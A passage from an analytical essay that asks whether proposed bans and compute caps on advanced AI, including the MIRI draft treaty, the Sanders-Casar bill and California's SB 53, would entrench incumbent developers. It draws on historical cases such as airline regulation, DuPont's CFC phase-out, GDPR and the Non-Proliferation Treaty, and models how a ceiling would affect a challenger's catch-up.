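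In the early 1980s DuPont resisted any extension of the rules. It helped organise a lobbying alliance of producers and users, and it stopped funding research on alternatives because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont said it supported international limits. A year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by the end of the century, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

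Maxwell and Briscoe think money explains much of the change. The substitutes were expected to cost five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill and capital to make them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the higher cost, since the coolant was a small part of the price. But nobody would buy the new chemicals until governments phased out the cheaper CFCs. The phase-out could turn a commodity business into a high-margin one with fewer than half a dozen major producers. Small producers, especially those in developing countries, stood to lose most.

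DuPont's managers gave a different account. One testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the 1988 decision in the week it was made. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already chosen its direction two years earlier, with the commercial prospects in mind.

Fear may also explain DuPont's position. The environmental group NRDC had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and won a settlement that required a decision on American CFC production by 1986. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, without a treaty, American companies would have been the only ones barred from using CFCs. DuPont had already lost business to Europe that way, so it had good reason to prefer a rule that bound everybody. It also wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten, which suggests that DuPont wasn't expecting a windfall.

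According to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, decades before CFCs were banned. A third story, that the company wanted the ban because its patents had run out, therefore looks wrong.

The substitutes are probably a better explanation of why DuPont could accept a phase-out than of why the phase-out happened. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves say that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. But DuPont's interests changed once it had committed itself, and by 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to move faster.

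The American rules gave each existing CFC producer allowances based on its 1986 production, so falling supply and rising prices could produce a windfall for the companies that had caused the problem. Congress took back part of the windfall with a tax and limited some of the substitutes that DuPont had planned to sell. An incumbent may also own the obvious substitute and find that its customers prefer another one. Electronics manufacturers, who bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

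Companies have competed over substitutes ever since. By 2018 Chemours, a DuPont spinoff, was selling a newer generation of refrigerants. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had asked the EPA to help ensure a "level playing field" against natural alternatives.

### European privacy law and the suppliers of websites

Researchers have better data on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018. The law restricts what companies may do with personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. To study the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, Johnson and colleagues repeatedly loaded more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

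Within a week of the deadline, the average site had gone from 14.5 vendors to 12.4, a drop of 15%. Sites mostly kept the large vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Market concentration rose by 25% among advertising vendors and by 17% overall, from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly). The market as a whole therefore remained very fragmented. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports the same 15% drop and 17% rise.

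By the end of the year, the effect had mostly disappeared. Sites used about as many vendors as before, and overall concentration had returned to its old level. A difference of about 6% remained only in advertising, where regulators had complained most.

The recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could ignore the law. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last. Websites had also been adding vendors for years and would probably have added more in 2018 without the law, and that growth would hide part of any lasting effect. Because the GDPR affected websites worldwide, Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, and they trust the one-week figures most. They also counted the websites each vendor reached, which doesn't measure its revenue or its power over prices.

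The websites favoured large vendors by choice, perhaps because these offered better products or looked legally safer. A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier under strict liability rules might prefer a large one for the same reasons.

### Biological weapons, cloning and the bomb

Outright bans have given incumbents much less of an advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, and it gave them nine months after it took effect to destroy what they had or divert it to peaceful purposes. It made no exception for the countries with the most advanced programmes, such as the United States, which had renounced its own in 1969.

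Still, the ban affected some countries more than others. Biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, and some American advisers argued in 1969 that the United States had no interest in helping to develop a weapon that much poorer countries could copy. Nuclear powers also gave up less, because they were still allowed nuclear weapons. The convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then gained an advantage by secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

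When countries banned human reproductive cloning, no company had cloned a child or had customers to lose, so there were no incumbents to protect. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. European countries began signing a protocol against cloning people in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. Fertility clinics went on selling other treatments, which cloning had never threatened to replace. Because these bans came before there was an industry, they are weak evidence about what happens when rich leaders already sell something close to the banned product.

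The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is much closer to what critics of AI limits fear. It recognises as a nuclear-weapon state any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that deadline, China by little more than two years. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, while these five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

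The exemption was unusually generous because it covered future weapons as well as existing ones. The five could keep improving their arsenals, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. An AI treaty would copy this arrangement only if it let companies that had reached a certain capability by a set date keep advancing, and barred everyone else from reaching that capability.

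Even so, the treaty did not stop every other country from acquiring nuclear weapons. India called it discriminatory, refused to join and tested a device in 1974. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 before testing a bomb in 2006. That makes four more nuclear powers in over half a century, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the treaty, since American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back.

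### What separates the cases

Three features mainly distinguish the rules that protected incumbents from those that did not: an exemption for existing holders, a gatekeeper who could decide which newcomers to admit, and a legal substitute that the leading companies controlled.

| Case | Exemption for existing holders | Discretionary gatekeeper | Leaders owned a permitted substitute | Result for the leaders |
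|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 1938–1978 | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Safe from new trunk airlines, but ordinary profits |
| Trucking from 1935 | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Excess returns of about 15% of revenue |
| Cigarette advertising ban | Established brands stayed on sale | No | Yes, brands that smokers already knew | More concentration, but a new leader by 1983 |
| Tobacco settlement | Yes, up to a past market share | No | Not relevant | Higher prices, with some sales lost to cheap rivals |
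| CFC aerosol ban | No | No | No | Lost sales and idle capacity |
| CFC phase-out | Allowances based on past output | Partly: regulators also limited substitutes | Yes | A more profitable market in prospect, with part of the windfall taxed away |
| GDPR | No | No | Large vendors looked safer | A brief gain in share, lasting longer in advertising |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Partly, in nuclear weapons | No legal advantage, and a secret one for a violator |
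| Human cloning | No holders existed | No | Not relevant | No leaders to protect |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Not relevant | Five recognised powers, and four more outside the treaty |

A gatekeeper, meaning a regulator that decides who may enter the industry, seems to matter most for how long incumbents stay protected. In tobacco and nuclear weapons, outsiders got around the incumbents' exemption by not joining the agreement. New airlines could avoid the regulator only by flying within a single state. But established airlines and truckers had an exemption as well as a gatekeeper, so we can't tell from these cases what a gatekeeper would do alone.

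DuPont provides the best test of whether owning the substitute protects an incumbent, because it faced two restrictions on the same group of chemicals. It lost business under the first, when others owned the replacement, and saw an opportunity in the second, when it expected to own the replacement itself. The comparison is imperfect because the first restriction covered mainly the United States and the second covered most of the world, which would have made the second easier for DuPont to bear in any case.

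None of these cases exactly matches a ban on superintelligence. The CFC phase-out removed an old product and made room for a new one. A ban on superintelligence that spared existing models would block the new product and leave the old ones in use, so the incumbents would already own the best permitted substitute. Unlike DuPont, however, they would lose the product they had planned to make their future profits from.

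Ten cases can't establish how often restrictions protect incumbents. Economists and historians return to airlines and tobacco because something went wrong there, while safety rules that left their industries much as they were get less attention. The results are also hard to combine, since they include fares, market shares, expected profits and numbers of warheads. Borenstein and Rose similarly argue that there have been too few deregulations to separate their causes. The cases do show that restrictions sometimes protect the leaders and sometimes don't. They give more reason to suspect a rule of protecting incumbents when it exempts those already in the market and lets an official choose who may join them.

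## Whom would the proposed bans and caps actually bind?

Advocates of a prohibition reply that it would stop the leading developers and affect almost no one else. That is true of the proposals that set their limit above today's models, but much less true of the most detailed one, a draft treaty that would put even three AI servers at a university under international monitoring. A limit on training computation can also fail to restrain the leaders, because they need less computation each year to reach the same capability.

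### Limits above today's models

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports the project. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and says that companies hope to build it in the coming decade. A law on these lines would take no existing product off the market. It would stop only those trying to build superintelligence, and few organisations apart from the incumbents can afford to try. Legislators would have to write a test for when a model has crossed the line and decide who applies it, because the statement does neither.

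The *FAQ* of PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group, proposes to ban only the development of the largest general-purpose systems, and says almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal. The ban would end once people knew how to build provably safe AI and had it under democratic control. PauseAI mainly wants a treaty, which China would have to sign too. The FAQ gives no FLOP threshold for the ban and doesn't say who would decide whether the conditions for ending it had been met.

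Such a ban probably wouldn't affect a firm that makes software for reading X-rays, so PauseAI's reply is right about most of the industry. But the proposal also comes close to the arrangement critics fear, because it sets the limit just above the incumbents' best models and lets them keep selling those models.

ControlAI, another campaign group, separates superintelligence from what it calls "precursors", as Leahy and Alfour explain in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. They think a country should forbid anyone to build superintelligence, meaning AI that can outsmart and outcompete humanity, even if other countries don't. Precursors include chips, training techniques and the AI systems people already use. Because these have ordinary economic and military value, Leahy and Alfour want treaties to monitor and regulate them, with obligations that begin only when enough countries have joined.

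The ban itself would spare small firms, but the rules on precursors might not. Leahy and Alfour define a precursor as any tool, technique, equipment or resource that is critical to developing superintelligence, a definition that could cover much of the AI industry. They also say American companies have damaged national security, in part through open-source releases and the publication of key techniques. They don't ask for a ban on open-weight models, but a treaty that followed their reasoning could restrict the releases many challengers depend on, while companies that keep their best models' weights private would lose much less.

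ControlAI opposes a national ban on new data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Leahy and Alfour object that this would weaken the United States, and that companies could still pursue superintelligence by improving their algorithms in the data centres they already have. They don't discuss the effect on competition, but a moratorium on construction would exempt existing data centres, so companies that own many of them would have computing power that a newcomer couldn't build. A newcomer could rent computing power, though probably at a higher price, and incumbents that were counting on new capacity would also suffer.

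### A draft treaty with numbers

Campaigners rarely say exactly where they would draw the line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, do say, in a full draft treaty with commentary. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. They offer the figures as best guesses:

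- Anyone may carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It has to give officials access to all its training code and data, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

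The draft article clearly requires approval for the middle band, but the commentary describes that band as "requiring reporting but not approval". The difference matters because a duty to get approval is licensing rather than paperwork.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would affect more than the largest training runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI chip, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the two-year run would cost about $560,000. Staff, data and failed attempts would add a lot, but plenty of start-ups could afford the total. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling, including the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times as much compute as the ceiling would allow.

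Firms that only adapt existing models would have more freedom. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. By that rule, a company could train a 70-billion-parameter model on roughly 24 billion tokens before it reached 10^22 FLOP and needed approval. A firm adapting a model for hospitals would seldom need that much text.

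The MIRI draft treaty would leave models already on sale alone. Scher and colleagues want to preserve the economic value of existing AI, and they mention running extant versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of chips. This form of grandfathering helps incumbents most, because it sets a ceiling far below their existing products without requiring them to withdraw those products. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, as a precedent for such a low ceiling. Unlike the MIRI draft, which doesn't make anyone delete a model, that treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of ships already afloat.

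The limit on further training reduces the incumbents' advantage by allowing them only slight improvements to their existing models. Open-weight models reduce it further because a challenger could start from one, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public.

The exemption might also be smaller if governments signed the treaty now. Scher and colleagues wrote that if existing models could do much to automate AI development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. In August 2025 they didn't think models had obviously reached that point. Leahy and Alfour already describe AI systems as doing most software development tasks, so by late 2026 that condition looks much closer to being met. Controls on use would fall mainly on the companies with the best models and the most customers.

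#### Chips and research

The chip rules would bind smaller operators than the other rules would. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to the treaty's technical body. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Inspectors would monitor how the owners used them, and nobody could transfer AI chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. If inspectors couldn't establish what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

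Scher and colleagues point out that few hobbyists own that much hardware, but university departments and start-ups often do. They suggest that the owner of a small cluster could move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers do now. That seems bearable for most users, but it would make small developers more dependent on the owners of large data centres, some of whom, such as Google, are incumbents.

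Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap on computation alone would fail within a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Their draft therefore restricts work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, on alternatives to machine learning, and on better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work outright and monitor the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Governments might interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations.

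Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would still be allowed. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. Many of them work for the incumbents, which would lose much of the work they pay those researchers to do. But a professor of machine learning would also have to change subject, and a challenger that couldn't afford many chips would lose its best hope of competing without them. The treaty would also hold back training on scattered hardware. Tursor accused the incumbents of wanting to do this, but they didn't write the treaty.

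#### Exceptions

The head of the technical body could allow training above the ceiling for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. The United States and China would jointly appoint that official, and either could veto the decision. Most incumbents are American or Chinese. A French or Indian developer would need the consent of both governments' inspectors for a run costing $10,000. Countries outside the treaty couldn't own or operate powerful AI chips.

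The draft treaty therefore has both features that made rules suspect in other industries, an exemption for existing holders and a gatekeeper. American aviation regulators could have let a new airline compete on the best routes, but outside the special exceptions, the treaty's inspectors could approve only models that used far less computation than the incumbents' existing ones. The treaty also doesn't give the leaders the right to keep advancing that the nuclear powers have under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

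### A ban followed by a licence

Sanders and Casar called their bill "forthcoming" when they announced it on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they hadn't released the full text. Their short published summary contains no compute threshold and no exemption for small developers, so whom the bill would bind depends mostly on its definition of superintelligence.

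That definition is unusually broad. It covers a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence concerns AI that outperforms all humans on essentially everything. The summary leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, and how many tasks count as a broad range. The definition separately covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

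Reason's claim that the bill would outlaw today's AI is therefore plausible, though a court might read the definition more narrowly. If the claim is right, the incumbents would suffer badly, since the new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Small firms would suffer too, because the ban applies to anyone who develops *or deploys* such a system. It could reach a start-up that never trained a model but built its customer-service product on another company's.

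The definition also includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This is harder on open-weight developers because, unlike companies that keep their weights private, they can't control who changes their models or how. Under this bill, their staff might face prison for releasing a model that a stranger could improve. The sponsors may not intend this, and they could avoid it by making developers responsible only for modifications they could reasonably foresee.

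The legislation would pair the permanent ban with a pause on "advanced AI development", a term the summary does not define. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the pause as temporary, but the summary gives no deadline for the rules and review process that would end it. The summary also does not specify whether a developer would have to pass the review before training an advanced model or only before releasing one.

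Either way, once the pause ended, the rule would work as licensing and give incumbents the advantages that licensing does. Congress could limit those advantages by charging fees in proportion to revenue or by reviewing only frontier models. According to the summary, the agency would focus its monitoring on "frontier AI systems", which suggests that the sponsors have the leaders in mind. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to make unauthorised cyberattacks, so it might order changes to models already on sale even if they fell short of superintelligence.

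The main terms compare as follows.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Threshold | Who is above it | Models already on sale | Who decides on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | No figure; better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody when it appeared | Stay on sale | Not stated |
| MIRI draft treaty | Large training runs and research that would make them more efficient | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models; approval needed from 10^22 | 50 to 100 models by mid-2025 | Stay on sale, with little further training | Head of the technical body, subject to American or Chinese veto |
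| PauseAI | Developing more powerful general-purpose systems | No figure in the FAQ | Nobody, if the line is today's frontier | Almost all stay legal | Not stated |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence, with separate rules for precursors | No figure; able to outcompete humanity | Nobody yet | Stay on sale, subject to rules on precursors | Left to the treaty |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence, and advanced development until model review exists | No figure; matches humans across a broad range of tasks | Disputed, perhaps today's leading models | Destroyed if they count as superintelligence, otherwise monitored | No exceptions listed; a new agency reviews models |

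### California's two tests

Legislators who want to spare small developers can look at California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, but it doesn't ban or cap anything. A developer's obligations depend on how much computation it uses in training and how much revenue it has. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

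Four invented companies show how the tests combine.

| Company | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 billion | All of them |
| B | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $40 million | Basic disclosure and incident reports |
| C | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 billion | None |
| D | 10^24 FLOP | $40 million | None |

Company B has fewer obligations than Company A. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* lists what every frontier developer must publish about a new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. Only a large developer must also publish its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* notes that only large developers must publish a yearly framework describing how they identify and reduce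 such risks.

These limits were partly a response to opponents' concerns. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that the bill's sponsors had responded by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and excluding models below the compute threshold.

Company B still isn't fully exempt, however small its revenue. But at $2 per chip per hour, its training run would have cost more than $100 million, and a company that can afford that can also afford to document which languages its model supports. The affiliate rule could matter more to a start-up controlled by a large company, because the parent's revenue would count towards the $500 million.

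Company C is a bigger problem for the law. It is rich and may have one of the world's best models, but it has no duties under the law because the revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold.

### Leaders below the compute threshold

Company C is more plausible than it looks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer.

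backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for treaties that rely on checking computation. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, and guessed that one of them had taken about 3 × 10^26. If so, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53, since one run above the line is enough. But the duty to publish a report applies to each new *frontier model*, so many of its releases could escape that duty. A cap of 10^26 would have allowed Anthropic to train most of its 2026 models exactly as it did.

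The problem gets worse with time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues used. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Leahy and Alfour give a more extreme example. Training the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training an equivalent now costs about $73.

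A fixed cap can even protect the leaders from competition if they have better methods than everyone else. Suppose an incumbent can train a certain model with 6 × 10^25 operations, while a challenger whose methods are a year behind needs six times as many, or 3.6 × 10^26. Under a cap of 10^26, only the incumbent could build the model. Without the cap, the challenger could make up for its weaker methods by buying more computation.

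That advantage would last longer if the incumbent's methods spread slowly. Leahy and Alfour complain that AI companies publish important techniques and that their employees leave for foreign rivals. A challenger held back by a cap would rely on those leaks to catch up, so tighter secrecy would strengthen the incumbent's advantage.

Legislators could limit what a model achieves instead of what goes into it. Kaplan discusses limiting pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer teaches it to solve problems or follow instructions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies use loss, with other measurements, to set common limits. A loss limit would treat efficient and wasteful developers alike. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its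 model much better at writing code, for example. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities, but chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

### Start-ups and a lower threshold

If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses many of the leaders' models, a lower one would catch more of them, but it would also catch more challengers. A draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote in 2026 treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks argued the start-ups' case against it in October, writing that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*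 reports that in late November he argued that the threshold was about a hundred times below the leading models and that richer companies could absorb compliance costs more easily.

Sacks is right that a start-up can reach 10^25 operations, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip per hour. More companies will be able to afford that as chips improve, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar point about the much higher threshold in SB 53. But Sacks puts the frontier at roughly 10^27, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's figure. Most of Anthropic's recent models used at most a tenth of 10^27, so a threshold of 10^25 is much closer to them than Sacks suggests. EconoTimes' report of his remarks doesn't name a start-up that the bill would cover.

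A legislator could answer much of the complaint by combining a low compute threshold with California's revenue test. A rule for companies that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP *and* earned more than $500 million would cover an efficient incumbent like Company C and exempt most start-ups. The numbers would need regular revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to act on them.

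Exempting small companies works for duties such as publishing reports, where the exemption does little harm. It doesn't work for a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners want the ban because they think a single such system could kill everyone, whoever built it, so they can hardly exempt a developer for having less than $500 million in revenue.

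## Would a cap freeze the ranking of AI companies or let rivals catch up?

A ceiling on capability should help rivals catch up, because the leader has to stop at the ceiling while they can keep advancing until they reach it. A rule that slows every company equally would instead preserve the leader's advantage. Rivals that match the leader's models may still lack its customers and data centres.

### A leader and a challenger four months behind

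This example also uses two invented companies, but they are much closer together. Leader's best model scores 100 and Challenger's scores 96. Each company normally gains one point a month, so Challenger is four months behind.

| Rule | Leader after a year | Challenger after a year | When Challenger reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 112 | 108 | After 4 months |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | After 4 months |
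| Everyone moves at half speed | 106 | 102 | After 8 months |
| Only Leader moves at half speed | 106 | 108 | After 4 months |
| Everyone stops where they are | 100 | 96 | Never |

With no limit, Challenger reaches 100 in four months, but Leader is at 104 by then. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. With a ceiling at 100, Challenger draws level after four months, and neither company can pull ahead while the ceiling holds. If the ceiling is temporary, they restart level, so a pause of four months or more would erase Leader's whole advantage.

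If everyone moves at half speed, the gap stays at four points, but Challenger takes eight months instead of four to match each of Leader's models.

If the speed limit applies only to Leader, Challenger catches up after eight months, at 104, and then passes it. Pacing rules that cover only the most capable models would probably have this effect until Challenger got close enough to the frontier to be covered too. Amodei's claim that pacing helps challengers is plausible for a rule that slows only the leaders, but not for one that slows everybody.

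To freeze the ranking completely, a government would have to stop each company at its own level. The simplest pause in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, would stop the frontier companies this way. They might have to spend all their computing power on serving customers and none on training, so the second-placed company would stay second. MIRI's draft treaty would set a ceiling far below the models already on sale, which would have much the same effect.

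A cap far above today's models, such as a ban on superintelligence, would leave the race as it is until a company came near the limit. If the cap were 110, Leader would reach it in ten months and Challenger in fourteen.

All of this assumes that Challenger keeps gaining a point a month. It might gain faster, because challengers can train their models on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. The AI Futures Project expects that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. If so, a speed limit would help preserve the gap even against foreign companies that didn't have to obey it. This effect matters less under a ceiling, since challengers could still copy Leader's model at 100.

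Challenger might also slow down or give up. Its investors are paying for the chance to win the market, and under a ceiling they could hope for only a share of it. If they stopped paying, Leader would keep its lead because no rival could afford to catch up. This seems to be the biggest problem a ceiling would create for developers trying to catch up, and it would affect start-ups more than developers backed by a rich parent company or a government.

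In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered a new AI company that same month, and when the news came out, critics suspected that he wanted the pause in order to catch up. Nobody has proved that this was his motive. But the letter proposed a ceiling at the leader's level, which favours challengers. Six months would still have been too short for Musk, whose company's first model trailed GPT-4 when it appeared that November. Anyone who thinks the pause would have protected OpenAI has to explain why its competitors would not have used the time to catch up.

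### An equal limit on compute

Epoch AI's model of AI progress allows a rough estimate of how much better methods are worth under a compute cap:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods. Epoch AI estimates k at 0.168 and finds that b rises by about 0.297 a year at the frontier. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives the sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

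A four-month lead is therefore worth about 1.8 times the compute (the cube root of six, since four months is a third of a year). If the law allows both companies 10^26 operations, Leader can build a model that Challenger would need 1.8 × 10^26 operations to match. If Challenger learns of each improvement four months late, this advantage lasts as long as the cap.

On Epoch AI's scale, that advantage is about 0.1 units, roughly 70% of the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The frontier as a whole has been rising by 0.55 units a year, so a company four months behind in both methods and compute trails by about 0.18 units. An equal cap that both companies could afford to reach would remove the compute part of that gap, which is a little under half. It would remove less if methods now drive more of the progress, as Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models suggests.

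These figures are all imprecise. Epoch AI's range for the yearly fall runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, so a four-month lead could be worth anything from no extra compute to 3.7 times the compute.

A cap's effect on the ranking also depends on whether it limits the amount of compute a company can use or the share. One AI Futures Project proposal would have frontier companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. If Leader owns a million chips and Challenger 200,000, they could use up to 50,000 and 10,000 for this work, so Leader would keep its five-to-one advantage. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit applies equally to all frontier companies, so a government couldn't use it to punish one it disliked. But equal percentages preserve an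 unequal distribution of chips, whereas a fixed cap on each training run doesn't.

The duty to publish would help Challenger somewhat. Auditors would make sure companies published any capability advances that came out of the safety research, and competitors could use them.

### How far behind the challengers are

Four months is close to most recent estimates for open-weight models, the challengers that outsiders can measure most easily. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag by finding when a proprietary model on public sale had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

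Such figures depend partly on when the lag is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day each day since and will keep growing until a better open model appears.

Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model can complete. Yaroslavvb's tracker in *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows a lag of 2 to 3.5 months for recent models, down from nearly ten in December 2024.

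The largest estimate of the lag comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. If open models are eight months behind, they would catch up eight months after a cap stopped the leaders from advancing.

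These lags measure how much earlier the leaders reached the same level as their challengers. They predict how soon challengers would reach a cap only if challengers keep progressing as fast as the leaders did. So far they roughly have. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. But on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 31 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

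Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If Leader has an unreleased model at 103, Challenger would need seven months to catch up under a cap of 103, but could never catch up if legislators set the cap at 100 and let Leader sell what it had already trained.

The leading closed developers are also close to each other. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, which suggests a gap of a few months. A cap might therefore mostly affect the ranking among these companies, since they already have the customers and chips that a start-up lacks.

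### What a ceiling leaves the leaders, and what it takes away

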